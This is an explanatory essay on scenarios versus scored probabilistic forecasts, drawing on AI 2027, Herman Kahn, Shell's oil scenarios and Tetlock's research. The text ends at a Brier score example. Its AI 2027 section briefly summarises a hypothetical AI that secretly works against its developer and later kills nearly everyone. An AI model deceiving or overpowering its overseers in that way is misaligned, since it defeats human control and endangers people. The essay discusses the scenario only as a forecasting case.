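# Scenarios as tools for thinking and forecasts as claims to be scored: which standard fits AI 2027 and similar AI scenarios

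## What is the difference between a scenario and a forecast?

A scenario describes a sequence of events that could lead from the present to some future state. A forecast is a claim about what will happen. The most exact kind, a probabilistic forecast, gives the probability that a clearly defined event will happen by a given date. Businesses and governments use both scenarios and forecasts, but the people who make them work in different traditions and disagree about what makes one good. Most scenario planners hold that a story about the future is a tool for thinking, and that marking it right or wrong misses the point. Forecasting researchers hold that anyone who makes a claim about the future should attach a probability to it and let others score it afterwards.

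The disagreement matters for artificial intelligence because of *AI 2027*, a dated story that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI overtakes the best humans at every kind of mental work before the end of 2027. *AI 2027* has the form of a scenario, but the AI Futures Project offered it as its best guess. If the dates turn out wrong, a planner and a forecaster will draw different conclusions.

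### What planners mean by a scenario

The word "scenario" comes from the Italian commedia dell'arte, where it meant an outline of the play's plot with instructions for the people working behind the scenes. Military strategists and then companies, most famously Shell, adopted the word for stories about the future, and its meaning loosened. Complaints about the confusion became common in the field's journals. To test them, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) collected more than 400 full and partial definitions in *Defining scenario*, and found much more agreement than the complaints implied. In their synthesis, a scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future and about forces outside the organization that uses it. It belongs to a set of scenarios that are meaningful alternatives to one another.

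By that last test, a single story hardly counts as a scenario. Ordinary usage is looser, and it helps to call any described sequence of events a "scenario" and the planners' version a "planning scenario". A planning scenario is usually one of a contrasting set, and its writers mean it to improve decisions, not to predict what will happen. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, write that planners develop a small set of contrasting futures and use them to strengthen strategy "without trying to predict the future".

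The usual method for building scenarios is called intuitive logics. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes it in eight stages. The group chooses an issue, lists the forces that drive it, and links those forces into clusters of cause and effect. For each cluster, it imagines the two most extreme plausible outcomes. It then ranks the clusters by uncertainty and importance, and uses the top two as the axes of a two-by-two grid. The group writes a short description of each of the four corners and develops it into a story, but never has to say how likely any corner is.

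### The oil price, written both ways

Oil is a good example because its price was hard to forecast in 2026. On February 11, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026) forecast that Brent crude, the international benchmark, would average $58 a barrel in 2026 and $53 in 2027. World production was exceeding demand and stocks were growing. Seventeen days later, the US-Israeli war on Iran began. It disrupted the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20% of global oil supplies, according to MarineLink's *As Global Stockpiles Dry Up, US EIA Rises Oil Price Forecast* (2026). The EIA's forecast for the 2026 average was $79 in its March 2026 release and $96 in its October 2026 *Short-Term Energy Outlook*.

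Suppose that an airline now wants to think about the oil price in 2027. A scenario planner might hand it two invented stories:

In a scenario called "The long squeeze", convoys keep some oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, but attacks on tankers continue and insurers keep raising their rates. By summer the importing countries have run down their reserves. Refiners short of diesel outbid one another for crude, Brent passes $130, and airlines drop the routes with the fewest passengers.

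In a scenario called "The flood", a ceasefire holds from March. Gulf producers need money and reopen every well they can, while exporters keep using the detours they found during the war. Oil reaches the market faster than demand recovers. By December Brent is under $60, and an airline that locked in its fuel at $100 is losing money to rivals that did not.

The airline would check whether its fuel contracts and fleet plans could survive each story. A forecaster would give it a single sentence, such as "There is a 30% chance that the Brent spot price will average more than $100 a barrel over the calendar year 2027." (The 30% is invented, like the stories.) The forecast leaves out the ceasefire and the insurers, but the airline can use it to judge how seriously to take the possibility, which it can't do from the stories.

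The EIA's own October figure for 2027, $84, is a point forecast, a common third type that gives a single number with no probability attached. Readers can later measure how far off it was, but it doesn't show how surprised the agency would be by $110. As forecasts often do, it also rests on a scenario, in which convoys, bypass routes and ship-to-ship transfers let Middle Eastern exports recover over the forecast period.

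If Brent averages $110 in 2027, the forecaster who said 30% will have done worse than a rival who said 60%, and a formula such as the Brier score can measure the difference. One result does not show that 30% was a bad estimate, since things with a 30% chance happen fairly often, but scores over many such questions separate good forecasters from poor ones. The same result does not count against the planner who wrote "The flood" in this way. It would be fair to criticize the planner if both stories left out whatever hurt the airline, or if the airline read them and then did what it would have done anyway.

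### Plausibility and probability

A plausible story is one that seems possible because its causes fit together and nothing known rules it out. Two contradictory stories can both be plausible, and calling them plausible does not rank them by likelihood. But the probabilities in a forecast must be consistent with one another. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance to an average above $100, they must give a 70% chance to $100 or less, and if they raise the first number, they have to lower the second.

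Planners have a reason to prefer asking whether a scenario is plausible, even though that is a weaker judgment than how probable it is. According to Derbyshire and colleagues, a probability draws on past events and current knowledge, and it requires a list of the possibilities in advance. An extreme outcome that nobody has thought through will get a low probability or be left off the list, and a company that looks only at the probabilities will ignore it. Asking what is plausible should lead people to consider a wider range of outcomes.

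In practice, people may not distinguish "plausible" from "probable". Derbyshire and colleagues ran a simulated planning exercise during the coronavirus pandemic, on either further waves of the virus in the United Kingdom or the British housing market. Participants gave high and low extreme values for outcomes such as the number of deaths. Some were told to keep their values "probable", some "plausible", and some to make them "surprising". The probable and plausible groups gave values that did not differ significantly, while the surprising group gave more extreme ones. A follow-up analysis showed that participants understood "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way. The participants were supplying numbers for an exercise, so applying the result to readers of a published story is an inference. But it is still worrying for any author who calls a story merely plausible and expects readers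 to take that as weaker than "likely".

Scenario planners also sometimes make judgments about probability, which blurs their distinction between scenarios and forecasts. According to a guide on worker-participation.eu, a website about employee participation, all the scenarios in one process should be "equally complex, likely and ambiguous". Calling scenarios equally likely is a rough judgment about probability. Some schools of scenario work use probabilities openly. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, reviewed the history of the two terms and argued that planners should stop treating the choice between them as either/or.

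### Deciding whether the event happened

A probability is of little use if people cannot agree afterwards on what happened. Forecasters therefore write resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether a forecast event occurred. "Oil will go above $100 in 2026" is ambiguous because it does not say whether the price must exceed $100 for one month or on average over the year. The EIA's November 2026 *Short-Term Energy Outlook* gives an average of $124 for October, so the claim is true if one month is enough. But the October outlook still put the average for the whole year at $96. A usable question names the price series, the period, the publisher of the figures and the date on which someone will check them.

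Oil at least comes in barrels. The central terms in writing about AI have no such unit, as *AI 2027* shows.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is dated April 3, 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the group, wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. The entries start in mid-2025, come a few months apart until the end of 2026, and then go month by month through 2027. They follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up its own AI research. China steals one of these systems in February 2027. In March a new one can do the work of the best human programmers, and by September its successor is secretly working against the company. A committee of company and government people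 must then decide whether to keep using it, and the story has two endings. In the "race" ending they keep using it, and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches to a safer design and humans stay in control. *AI 2027* doesn't give its own definition of "AGI", artificial general intelligence, though the PDF edition links to Wikipedia. The term usually means AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can, and OpenBrain announces in July 2027 that it has achieved it. *AI 2027* defines superintelligence as an AI system "much better than the best human at every cognitive task", and it arrives in December 2027 in the race ending.

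Neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence" would make a good forecasting question as it stands. A press release could settle whether a company has announced AGI, but not whether it has built it. The definition of superintelligence specifies the level of ability, but not who would run the comparison or on which tasks. The group's later forecasts tie AGI to a separately defined milestone, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

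Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that *AI 2027* was a "scenario forecast", one of many possible futures, but the one that seemed most likely to its authors. In this report, a best-guess scenario means a single detailed story of this kind, which its authors offer as close to the most likely course of events. It differs from a planning scenario in what its authors assert, even when the two read alike.

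A story that describes the most likely outcome for every month can be calmer than its author should expect, which makes it hard to say what "most likely" means for a whole story. Lifland discussed this difficulty in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). If each month brings a 3% chance of some wild event, an author who writes down the likeliest outcome for every month will never include one. Yet the chance of at least one wild event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland said that the team tried to base the large claims, such as the timing and the degree of government involvement, on what it thought most likely, and then filled in specifics that it knew were individually improbable.

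### The most likely year and the middle year

A best-guess scenario also has to put its events in some year, and readers can easily mistake the most likely year (the mode) for the median, which is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The two usually differ for inventions, because the possible dates extend further after the most likely year than before it. Something that does not exist yet cannot have arrived already, but it could take decades or never arrive.

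Here is a made-up forecast for an invention, as someone might have stated it at the start of 2026.

| Period | Chance that it arrives in the period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 14% | 40% |
| 2029 | 11% | 51% |
| 2030 | 8% | 59% |
| 2031–2040 | 25% (no single year above 5%) | 84% |
| After 2040, or never | 16% | |

The modal year is 2027, since no other year has a higher chance. The median falls near the end of 2029, where the right-hand column passes 50%. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 74% chance that the invention will *not* have arrived by the end of that year.

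If 2027 passes without the event and the forecaster learns nothing else, the remaining 74 percentage points must be rescaled to 100%, which puts the new median in 2031 or 2032. That is about two years later than the original median, although the forecaster's view of how hard the problem is hasn't changed. A later median is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the original probabilities were bad.

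*AI 2027* now includes a note saying that 2027 was its authors' modal (most likely) year for AGI at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, gives the April 2025 medians as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Several newspapers, including the Guardian, later compared the old modal year with newer medians and reported the gap as a change of mind. Kokotajlo's median did move, from 2028 to December 2030 by January 2026, but measuring from 2027 overstates the shift by a year. The AI Futures Project concedes that it had not reported the old medians very prominently, and the year in the title probably added to the confusion.

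### One miss, two verdicts

Suppose that December 2027 ends and no AI system is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. This would not show that a planning scenario had failed. The worker-participation.eu guide lists "never right or wrong" among the characteristics of a scenario, and a government that had used the story to improve its computer security might call it a success. The same outcome would count against a forecast, but only slightly if the forecaster had given the probabilities in the table, and heavily if the forecaster had said 90%.

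A reader who chooses between these standards after seeing the outcome can justify any verdict. An admirer can credit the hits as foresight and excuse the misses as illustration, while a critic can dismiss the same hits as obvious and mock the missed date. Different parts of a document may also need different standards. AI 2027 predicts in a footnote to its first entry that AI agents will score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, in mid-2025, and it would be reasonable to score that as a forecast. The race ending opens with the committee voting 6–4 to keep the suspect system running, and it would be silly to count that as an error if the real vote were 7–3.

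## Why did Herman Kahn and Shell deny that their scenarios were forecasts?

Scenario planners began saying in the 1960s that their scenarios were not predictions. An author can use this claim to excuse a story that misses its date, but the planners first made it before anyone could check the outcomes, so it was not simply an excuse. The two most influential cases are Herman Kahn, the American nuclear strategist who brought the word "scenario" into planning, and Royal Dutch/Shell, the oil company whose planners turned scenarios into a business tool. Kahn and Shell also made forecasts, some of them very confident.

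### Stories about nuclear war

Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US Air Force. In the late 1940s he began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, according to *The man who saw the future*, Art Kleiner's strategy+business profile of Pierre Wack, Shell's best-known planner. The writer Leo Rosten, a Hollywood acquaintance of Kahn's, suggested calling the stories "scenarios".

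Strategists had no record of wars between nuclear powers from which to estimate how often such wars start or how they end. A story could still make a planner think through how one might unfold. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), excerpted at length in Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), Kahn asked readers for "an unpleasant feat of imagination" in considering why a sane leader might start a nuclear war and how the two sides might fight and end it. A reader could learn from this without believing that any particular war was likely. One of Kahn's lessons was that if each side can destroy the other's forces by striking first, a minor crisis or an accident may be enough to start a war.

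Many people found the exercise indecent. Kahn answered them in *In Defense of Thinking* (Kahn, 1962), the first chapter of his book *Thinking about the Unthinkable*. He began with the trade that forced thousands of girls a year into brothels in Victorian England, years after it had largely ended on the Continent. He argued that people can't deal with a danger they refuse to discuss.

Kahn still valued numbers. In the 1960 book he wrote that only quantitative measures could communicate "even intuitive notions with any accuracy", a view that most forecasting researchers would share. He worried that numbers would look more certain than they were, so he qualified them with words such as "could" and "might". He also thought no one could estimate some probabilities, including the chance that missiles would perform far better or far worse in a real attack than in tests.

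Kahn gave his best-known definition of a scenario in *The Year 2000* (1967), which he wrote with Anthony Wiener, his colleague at the Hudson Institute. They defined scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events constructed to focus attention on causes and decision points. The definition doesn't involve probability, so a scenario about a war that never happens could be a good one if it showed a president where to stop.

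### The surprise-free projection

Kahn and Wiener also needed a way to choose among the endless sequences of events they could have described. In an article for *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a *Daedalus* issue on the work of a commission studying the future, they began with a surprise-free projection, "one that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility". They extended long-running trends such as urbanization, economic growth and the spread of literacy, then adjusted the result for whatever else they had reason to expect. For example, extending the population curve alone gave 7.2 billion people in 2000, while their surprise-free figure was 6.4 billion. From the projection they developed a "Standard World" and eight variations. In some of these, nations cooperated more closely, in some they turned inward, and in others the world was more violent.

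The definition only compares one possibility with another, so a surprise-free projection, like a modal year, can be more likely than any specific alternative and still be very unlikely. Kahn and Wiener wrote that it would be very surprising if any thirty-three-year period passed without many political and technological surprises. When they tested the idea on the past, they found that a surprise-free projection from 1900 would have missed the First World War, the fall of five dynasties and the Great Depression. Lifland described the same difficulty for *AI 2027*.

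They wrote that over several decades the curve of probabilities often looks very flat, with no course of events much more likely than the rest, so a writer who wants to explore any predictions at all must "to some extent 'make them up'". This is a good reason not to call the Standard World a forecast. They suggested that a sceptical reader might use the surprise-free projection mainly as something to disagree with and compare with other views.

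But the same article lists one hundred areas in which, they wrote, technological innovation "will almost certainly occur" by the end of the century. The book version of the list makes their denial awkward. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, quotes Kahn and Wiener saying that the book was not an attempt to predict "any particular aspect of the future", but also that responsible opinion considered each of the hundred innovations very likely and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases.

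Muehlhauser inferred that Kahn and Wiener gave each of the hundred innovations a probability above about 83%. They followed the hundred with twenty-five "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%, and the hundred were supposed to be more likely than that. Muehlhauser acknowledges that the wording allows other readings. But Kahn and Wiener said these innovations would "almost certainly" happen, which makes them forecasts regardless of what the preface calls them. A panel later judged about 45% of the hundred accurate.

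According to Daedalus, Kahn said at one of the commission's meetings that someone who "describes" the future and is wrong bears less responsibility than someone who recommends a policy. He said this to urge people to check their recommendations for mistakes. But his distinction is too lenient as a rule for authors, because officials act on descriptions too.

### Why Shell stopped trusting forecasts

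Wack, then head of planning at Shell's French company, and Ted Newland, a planner in London, each sought Kahn out in the 1960s. By then, according to strategy+business, Kahn was producing dozens of possible futures at a time, often using mainframe computers. Wack and Newland wanted something managers could use.

In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) described a planning system that Shell had run since 1965, which looked six years ahead and assumed more of the same. He thought such forecasts were dangerous because they were usually quite accurate. A forecast that assumes tomorrow will resemble today does well in quiet years, so managers learn to rely on it. It then fails at a major shift, when the company most needs a warning.

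Wack's examples came mostly from economics. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Stephen McNees of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had found that the best-known forecasters did well for more than half of the period since 1970, but made large errors on four occasions, mostly around recessions and recoveries. Wack also showed a major oil company's 1978 forecast of world demand, and by 1984 actual demand was far outside its range.

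This is decent evidence that such forecasts miss turning points, but not that scenarios catch them. It is also little evidence about probabilistic forecasts, which Wack did not compare with scenarios. A forecaster who had given a recession a 25% chance in the summer of 1981 would have told a company something useful.

### Scenarios that managers could not use

Wack's first attempt, in France, was a two-by-two grid. Natural gas might be plentiful or scarce, and the French government might or might not liberalize its oil market, which made four scenarios. They led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. (Such grids are now usual elsewhere, but Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, write that they were never central at Shell.)

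The four scenarios his team then built for the whole company did little better. The first continued current trends. In the second, governments in producing countries tripled their tax take. In the third, economic growth halved, and in the fourth, coal and nuclear power took business from oil. Wack thought the set was competent by the usual standards, since it covered a wide range and each story was consistent, but Shell's top managers couldn't use it.

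These managers were used to uncertainty. They regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling for oil that might not be there, but they had geological theory and comparisons with similar rock to guide them. The scenarios offered no such guidance. Wack called scenarios like these "first-generation". They set out the obvious uncertainties (oil may cost $20 or $40) and leave the manager to guess.

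The managers lacked a way to tell what was still uncertain from what was already settled. Wack called the settled part "predetermined elements", meaning the not-yet-visible consequences of events that have already happened or almost certainly will. His example was heavy monsoon rain in the upper Ganges basin. Anyone who knows the rain has fallen knows the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that.

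The team looked for the oil market's equivalent of the rain. It studied the producing countries one at a time and asked what each government would want. Iran was using up its reserves and would soon have reason to pump less and charge more. Saudi Arabia had oil to spare but was on course to earn more than it could usefully spend, so leaving oil in the ground would make sense. Demand for imported oil was rising fast in the United States, Europe and Japan. The planners concluded that the producers would soon refuse to pump as much as everyone else was counting on.

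### The six stories of 1972

In September 1972 Wack's team presented six scenarios to Shell's top managers. In the three "A" scenarios, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when the producers were due to renegotiate their price agreement with the companies. In the three "B" scenarios, there was somehow enough oil.

| Scenario | What happens | Wack's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Supply is disrupted and private enterprise finds the solution | Part of the most likely family |
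| A2 | Supply is disrupted and governments intervene | Part of the most likely family |
| A3 | Supply is disrupted, nobody finds a solution, and there is an energy crisis | Part of the most likely family |
| B1 | About ten years of low growth hold demand down to the available supply | Implausible, since a boom was starting and voters would not accept the unemployment |
| B2 | Producers and consumers compromise and the world muddles through | An artificial construct, useful for checking strategies |
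| B3 | Oil supply rises high enough to avoid any major change | Possible only with three miracles |

The B stories were meant to be rejected. Most Shell managers expected to go on drilling, building refineries and ordering tankers, and B3 showed them that this plan would work only if three miracles happened. The first was that every oil province would yield the reserves needed at once, though Shell's exploration staff gave each province only a 30% chance. Wack gives no figure for the combined chance. If the provinces were independent, three of them would all succeed 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time, and five of them about 0.2% of the time. The second miracle was that the producing countries would run down their only major asset to benefit their customers. The third was that, with no spare capacity anywhere, there would be no war, accident or sudden peak in demand.

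The presentation persuaded Shell's leaders, who adopted scenario planning in the central offices and the larger operating companies and began to warn governments informally about what was coming. Over the next few months, however, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on the scenarios. He called this a shock, and it changed his view of the purpose of scenario planning.

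Until then, he wrote, the team had tried to produce scenarios "we would not be ashamed of when we subsequently compared them with reality". The new goal was to make managers question their own picture of the world and, where necessary, change it. Shell's planners therefore started with a forecaster's goal of accuracy, and gave it up after scenarios they thought accurate had failed to influence most of the company.

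### The rapids

For the 1973 set, Wack's team dropped the B family of scenarios and treated the disruption as predetermined. It compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. The company would leave the calm river of the 1950s and 1960s and pass through rapids into a world of slower growth. The team said it did not know when the disruption would begin, how far the oil price would rise or how governments would respond.

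Many managers were still ordering tankers, so the planners also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, which they regarded as illusions. In one the disruption came five years late, and in the other fifteen. Five years was roughly the time needed to bring a new oil facility into service, and fifteen the time needed to pay it off. Managers who doubted the planners' date could use the phantoms to work out how much Shell would regret preparing too early, and compare that with the cost of being unprepared.

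The embargo came in October 1973. Wack wrote that any managers who had not been fully convinced by then soon became believers.

### The argument in steps

Wack's case for judging scenarios by something other than accuracy can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

Premise 1: Uncertainty is a permanent feature of the business environment, so nobody can deduce a single correct projection from the past.

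Premise 2: Managers make decisions inside a mental model of the world, and information that doesn't change the model won't change their behaviour.

A set of stories that trace causes to their effects can change a manager's mental model more effectively than a number can.

Planners should judge scenarios by whether managers come to see the world differently and act on that new view, not by whether events match the story.

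The premise about uncertainty is reasonable, but it only counts against forecasts that give a single figure without a probability. A forecaster who states a probability also accepts that the future is uncertain and says how uncertain it is.

The premise about mental models raises a bigger difficulty. Wack said that when colleagues praise a manager's judgment, it is because the manager's mental map matches the fundamentals of the real world. If so, a scenario has to make the map more accurate, not just change it. A vivid story that convinced a whole company of something false would pass the test in the conclusion, even though it would do great harm. Wack plainly believed his own story about oil, which may be why he did not dwell on this.

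The 1972 presentation is weak evidence that stories work better than numbers, since two-thirds of Shell's decision centres carried on much as before. Wack thought the 1973 scenarios did better because they addressed managers' deepest concerns. But the oil embargo began within months, and it would have changed minds at Shell even without the scenarios.

### The forecasts inside the scenarios

Wack ranked his scenarios by likelihood. He called the A family the most likely outcome and used low odds to discredit B3. He went further by calling the disruption predetermined. He wrote that prices would rise rapidly in the 1970s "no matter what happened in particular", which amounts to a forecast with a probability close to 100%. He left open the timing, the size of the rise and the response.

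In 1972, that forecast was right that the oil price would rise steeply before 1980, but wrong about the year and the trigger. According to strategy+business, Shell's planners told the company that the price could go from $2 a barrel to as much as $10, and it reached $13 by 1975. They expected the disruption in 1975, but it came two years early, and both phantoms guarded only against a crisis that came late. The planners had also expected producers to exploit a tight market at a scheduled negotiation. The actual embargo was a response to Western support for Israel in the Yom Kippur War, though the tight market made it far more effective.

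Shell's 2013 anniversary history makes the record look slightly better. It quotes a 1972 warning of a sharp price rise that might come "at any moment in the next few years". That wording fits October 1973 much better than the 1975 date in Wack's account does. Because the scenarios had no resolution criteria, a historian can choose whichever version fits what happened.

The same history credits the scenarios with gains of billions of dollars, because Shell sold refineries and other installations or decided not to replace them. It also says the scenarios helped the company anticipate the second oil shock of 1979 and the decline of the Soviet Union, but adds that they were never absolute predictions or forecasts. If Shell counts anticipating the events of 1973 and 1979 in the method's favour, it should also count the failures to anticipate others.

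Angela Wilkinson, who spent nearly a decade on Shell's scenario team, and Roland Kupers, a former senior executive there, make more modest claims for the scenarios. They interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the work. One recalled that when colleagues congratulated the team on getting the oil price right, the team replied, "We're not forecasters", and said they were more like personal trainers. Wilkinson and Kupers report having "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments, including the oil crises of the 1970s, better than other companies did. They say that the narrowly focused scenarios led to better decisions, but that the global ones did so "only indirectly".

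Their verdict deserves more weight than the anniversary book, since two former insiders had reason to claim more. It also fits Kleiner's account in strategy+business, which says that in 1971 Wack and Newland saw that change in the Arab world was about to upset the oil market, and that everybody in the industry knew this but nobody was prepared to act. In that case Shell's advantage, if it had one, was that it took seriously what its rivals also knew, though it didn't do so reliably. Kleiner credits the energy-crisis scenarios with helping Shell outgrow its competitors, but also says that Shell often ignored its own scenarios and made some extremely costly investments that they might have prevented.

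### The case for plausibility

A planner could accept all this and still refuse to attach probabilities. Wilkinson and Kupers defend that refusal most fully. Shell's planners rejected both Kahn's American approach, which came to assign degrees of likelihood, and a French approach that focused on what ought to happen. They asked instead that a scenario be plausible. For a time, Wack would consider any story his team could not logically rule out, until this produced too many stories.

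Part of the defence is that nobody can list all the outcomes in advance, a point Derbyshire and colleagues also make. Wilkinson and Kupers give the example of a computer model of the world energy system that Shell built for its 2007 scenarios. The model did not fit the financial crisis, the American shale-gas boom or Germany's faster exit from nuclear power, all of which came within a few years.

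The other reasons concern how executives behave in meetings. Managers don't have to be for or against a story, so they can discuss an unwelcome possibility without attacking the chief executive's plan. If the story comes with a probability, they can argue over the number or use it as an excuse. Shell found that managers would turn even unranked scenarios into a forecast if they could. Given three, they were tempted to pick the middle one as a best guess, and from 1989 the team usually wrote two.

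Fred Iklé, a strategist who took part in the same commission as Kahn, had already described much of the difficulty in Daedalus. He agreed with the planners that a prediction made to guide a choice has done its job if it leads to a better choice, even though often nobody can verify it afterwards. A person who buys a Ford, for example, will never know for sure how they would have fared with a Chrysler. But Iklé warned that without some way to tell good predictions from bad ones, people who study the future can't know whether they are making progress, and their work will remain "essentially dilettante".

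That objection still has force. A planner has to leave out nearly every story that is merely possible, which seems hard to do without some sense of what is likely. Wack threw out B1 because governments would not tolerate a decade of unemployment, which is in effect a judgment of probability. A manager with two plausible stories and one budget must also decide how much to spend on preparing for each. The participants studied by Derbyshire and colleagues tended to take "plausible" to mean "probable", and if readers do the same, they may supply their own odds when planners refuse to state any.

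Some practitioners have come close to agreeing. In the same strategy+business article, Kleiner describes advising an internet provider at the height of the dot-com boom. The group wrote three cheerful scenarios and a bleak one called "Gruel", in which the venture capital dried up. The clients largely ignored Gruel and went out of business. Kleiner later wished he had told them it was predetermined and not merely plausible, which would have meant giving them a forecast. Ramírez and Selin, who rejected the either/or choice, allowed for this, and J. Peter Scoblic and the psychologist Philip Tetlock later proposed a way to use scenarios and probabilities together.

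### What Shell says now

Shell still calls its scenarios "absolutely not predictions" on its website, and says they don't show even what will probably happen. It expects all of them to be wrong in some way. In a 2013 film on the same page, the economist Michael Jefferson says planners can't just "create a model, turn a handle", and the legal scholar Philip Bobbitt says the worst temptation in scenario planning may be to think it is about the future, when it is really about decisions in the present.

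Shell's disclaimer is probably also meant for investors. It tells readers that the scenarios are not Shell's strategy or business plan, a distinction any listed company would want investors to understand. Shell also denies that the scenarios describe what should happen, although according to its anniversary history, in 2008 it publicly supported the basic outcomes of one of its two energy scenarios, "Blueprints", over the other, "Scramble".

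Shell's 2025 Energy Security Scenarios include one called "Surge", in which AI raises productivity and economic growth, and energy demand rises with them. Shell presents Surge as one of three possible worlds, so if AI does little for growth, nothing the company asserted will have been wrong.

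## Why does Tetlock's tradition require forecasts to be scored?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock watched experts make large claims about the future without having to admit a mistake. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he described how Americans argued about the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. Liberals feared that President Reagan's hard line was pushing the Soviet leadership back towards Stalinism. Conservatives thought the country could be contained but would never change. Nobody expected Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, which ended with the collapse of the Soviet Union, yet afterwards nearly everyone felt they had been right. Conservatives said that American pressure had forced the change, and liberals had their own explanation.

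Neither side had said in advance what evidence would count against its view. Tetlock began collecting predictions that could be checked against events, and he published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

### Twenty years of predictions

Between the mid-1980s and 2003, Tetlock questioned 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that experts answered each question by dividing ten points among three outcomes according to how likely each one seemed. For a question about the next election, the outcomes might be that the government would lose ground, hold its position or grow stronger. For one about economic growth, they might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. The three outcomes covered every possibility, so Tetlock could compare the expert's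 points with whatever happened.

WNYC Studios reports more than 82,000 predictions, while Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* reports more than 28,000. Both figures probably describe the same data, since each answer consisted of three numbers and 82,000 divided by three is about 27,000.

Tetlock compared the experts with chance, simple rules and statistical models. Someone relying on chance would assign each of the three outcomes a one-third probability. A simple rule might predict that whatever has been happening will continue. Most of the experts did only slightly better than chance, according to Arc Digital, and those who appeared most in the media did worst. Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that both the simple rules and the more complex models beat the experts, but some other people did worse than the experts.

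In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said the major finding was that political experts are "pretty seriously overconfident".

Some experts predicted much better than others, and the difference had to do with how they thought. Tetlock called people who explain most things with one big idea "hedgehogs", and people who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them "foxes". Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variance in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' less than 7%. Foxes predicted better inside their own field than outside it, while hedgehogs predicted worse inside theirs, perhaps because knowing more facts gave them more ways to defend their big idea.

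Even the best foxes left 80% of the variance unexplained, so the study offers little support for forecasting. But it does show that people differ in how well they forecast, which nobody could have learned from the experts' reputations.

### "Right, but the timing was off"

Tetlock also checked whether experts changed their minds when they were wrong. Many changed them less than they should have and explained away their errors. CXO Advisory, an investment-research site, lists three of the excuses in the book: the timing was off, the event almost happened, or the expert was unlucky.

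Any of these excuses can be true. Shell's planners were two years off on the timing of the oil disruption, yet they understood a good deal about the oil market. But an expert can keep using the timing excuse indefinitely. Someone who predicts a recession every year will eventually be right, and can then say that the earlier predictions were just premature.

"It almost happened" can be a fair point too. In 1995 Quebec voted against independence from Canada by 50.6% to 49.4%, and anyone who had predicted the opposite could reasonably say it was close. But then the people who predicted the actual result should admit they were almost wrong. An expert who takes partial credit for narrow misses and full credit for narrow successes will end up with a flattering record whatever happens.

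Probabilities let experts express the uncertainty behind these excuses honestly and in advance. An expert who is unsure of the timing can spread the probability over several years, as in the table of arrival dates for an invention, and get some credit if the event comes late. An expert who thinks a referendum will be close can say 55%, and the score will suffer little if the vote goes the other way. Bad luck should even out over many forecasts, so an expert who claims to have been unlucky on forty questions out of fifty probably just made bad forecasts.

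Words such as "likely" are too vague to score, because the speaker and the listener can attach different numbers to them. *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future* (Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff put the plan's chance of success at 30%. The report that reached President Kennedy said it had "a fair chance", which he took as encouragement.

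The probability also needs resolution criteria. Without them, an expert who gave a 90% chance of "serious unrest" can decide afterwards what counts as serious. If the probability and the criteria are fixed in advance, the expert can still offer any of the excuses Tetlock catalogued, but they won't change the score.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of q, the score is (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. (Some tournaments add up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question.)

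Here are three invented forecasts by one person:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the governing party win the election? | 90% | Yes | (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 |
| Will the central bank cut interest rates by June? | 60% | No | 0.6² = 0.36 |
| Will the two countries sign a treaty this year? | 20% | No | 0.2² = 0.04 |

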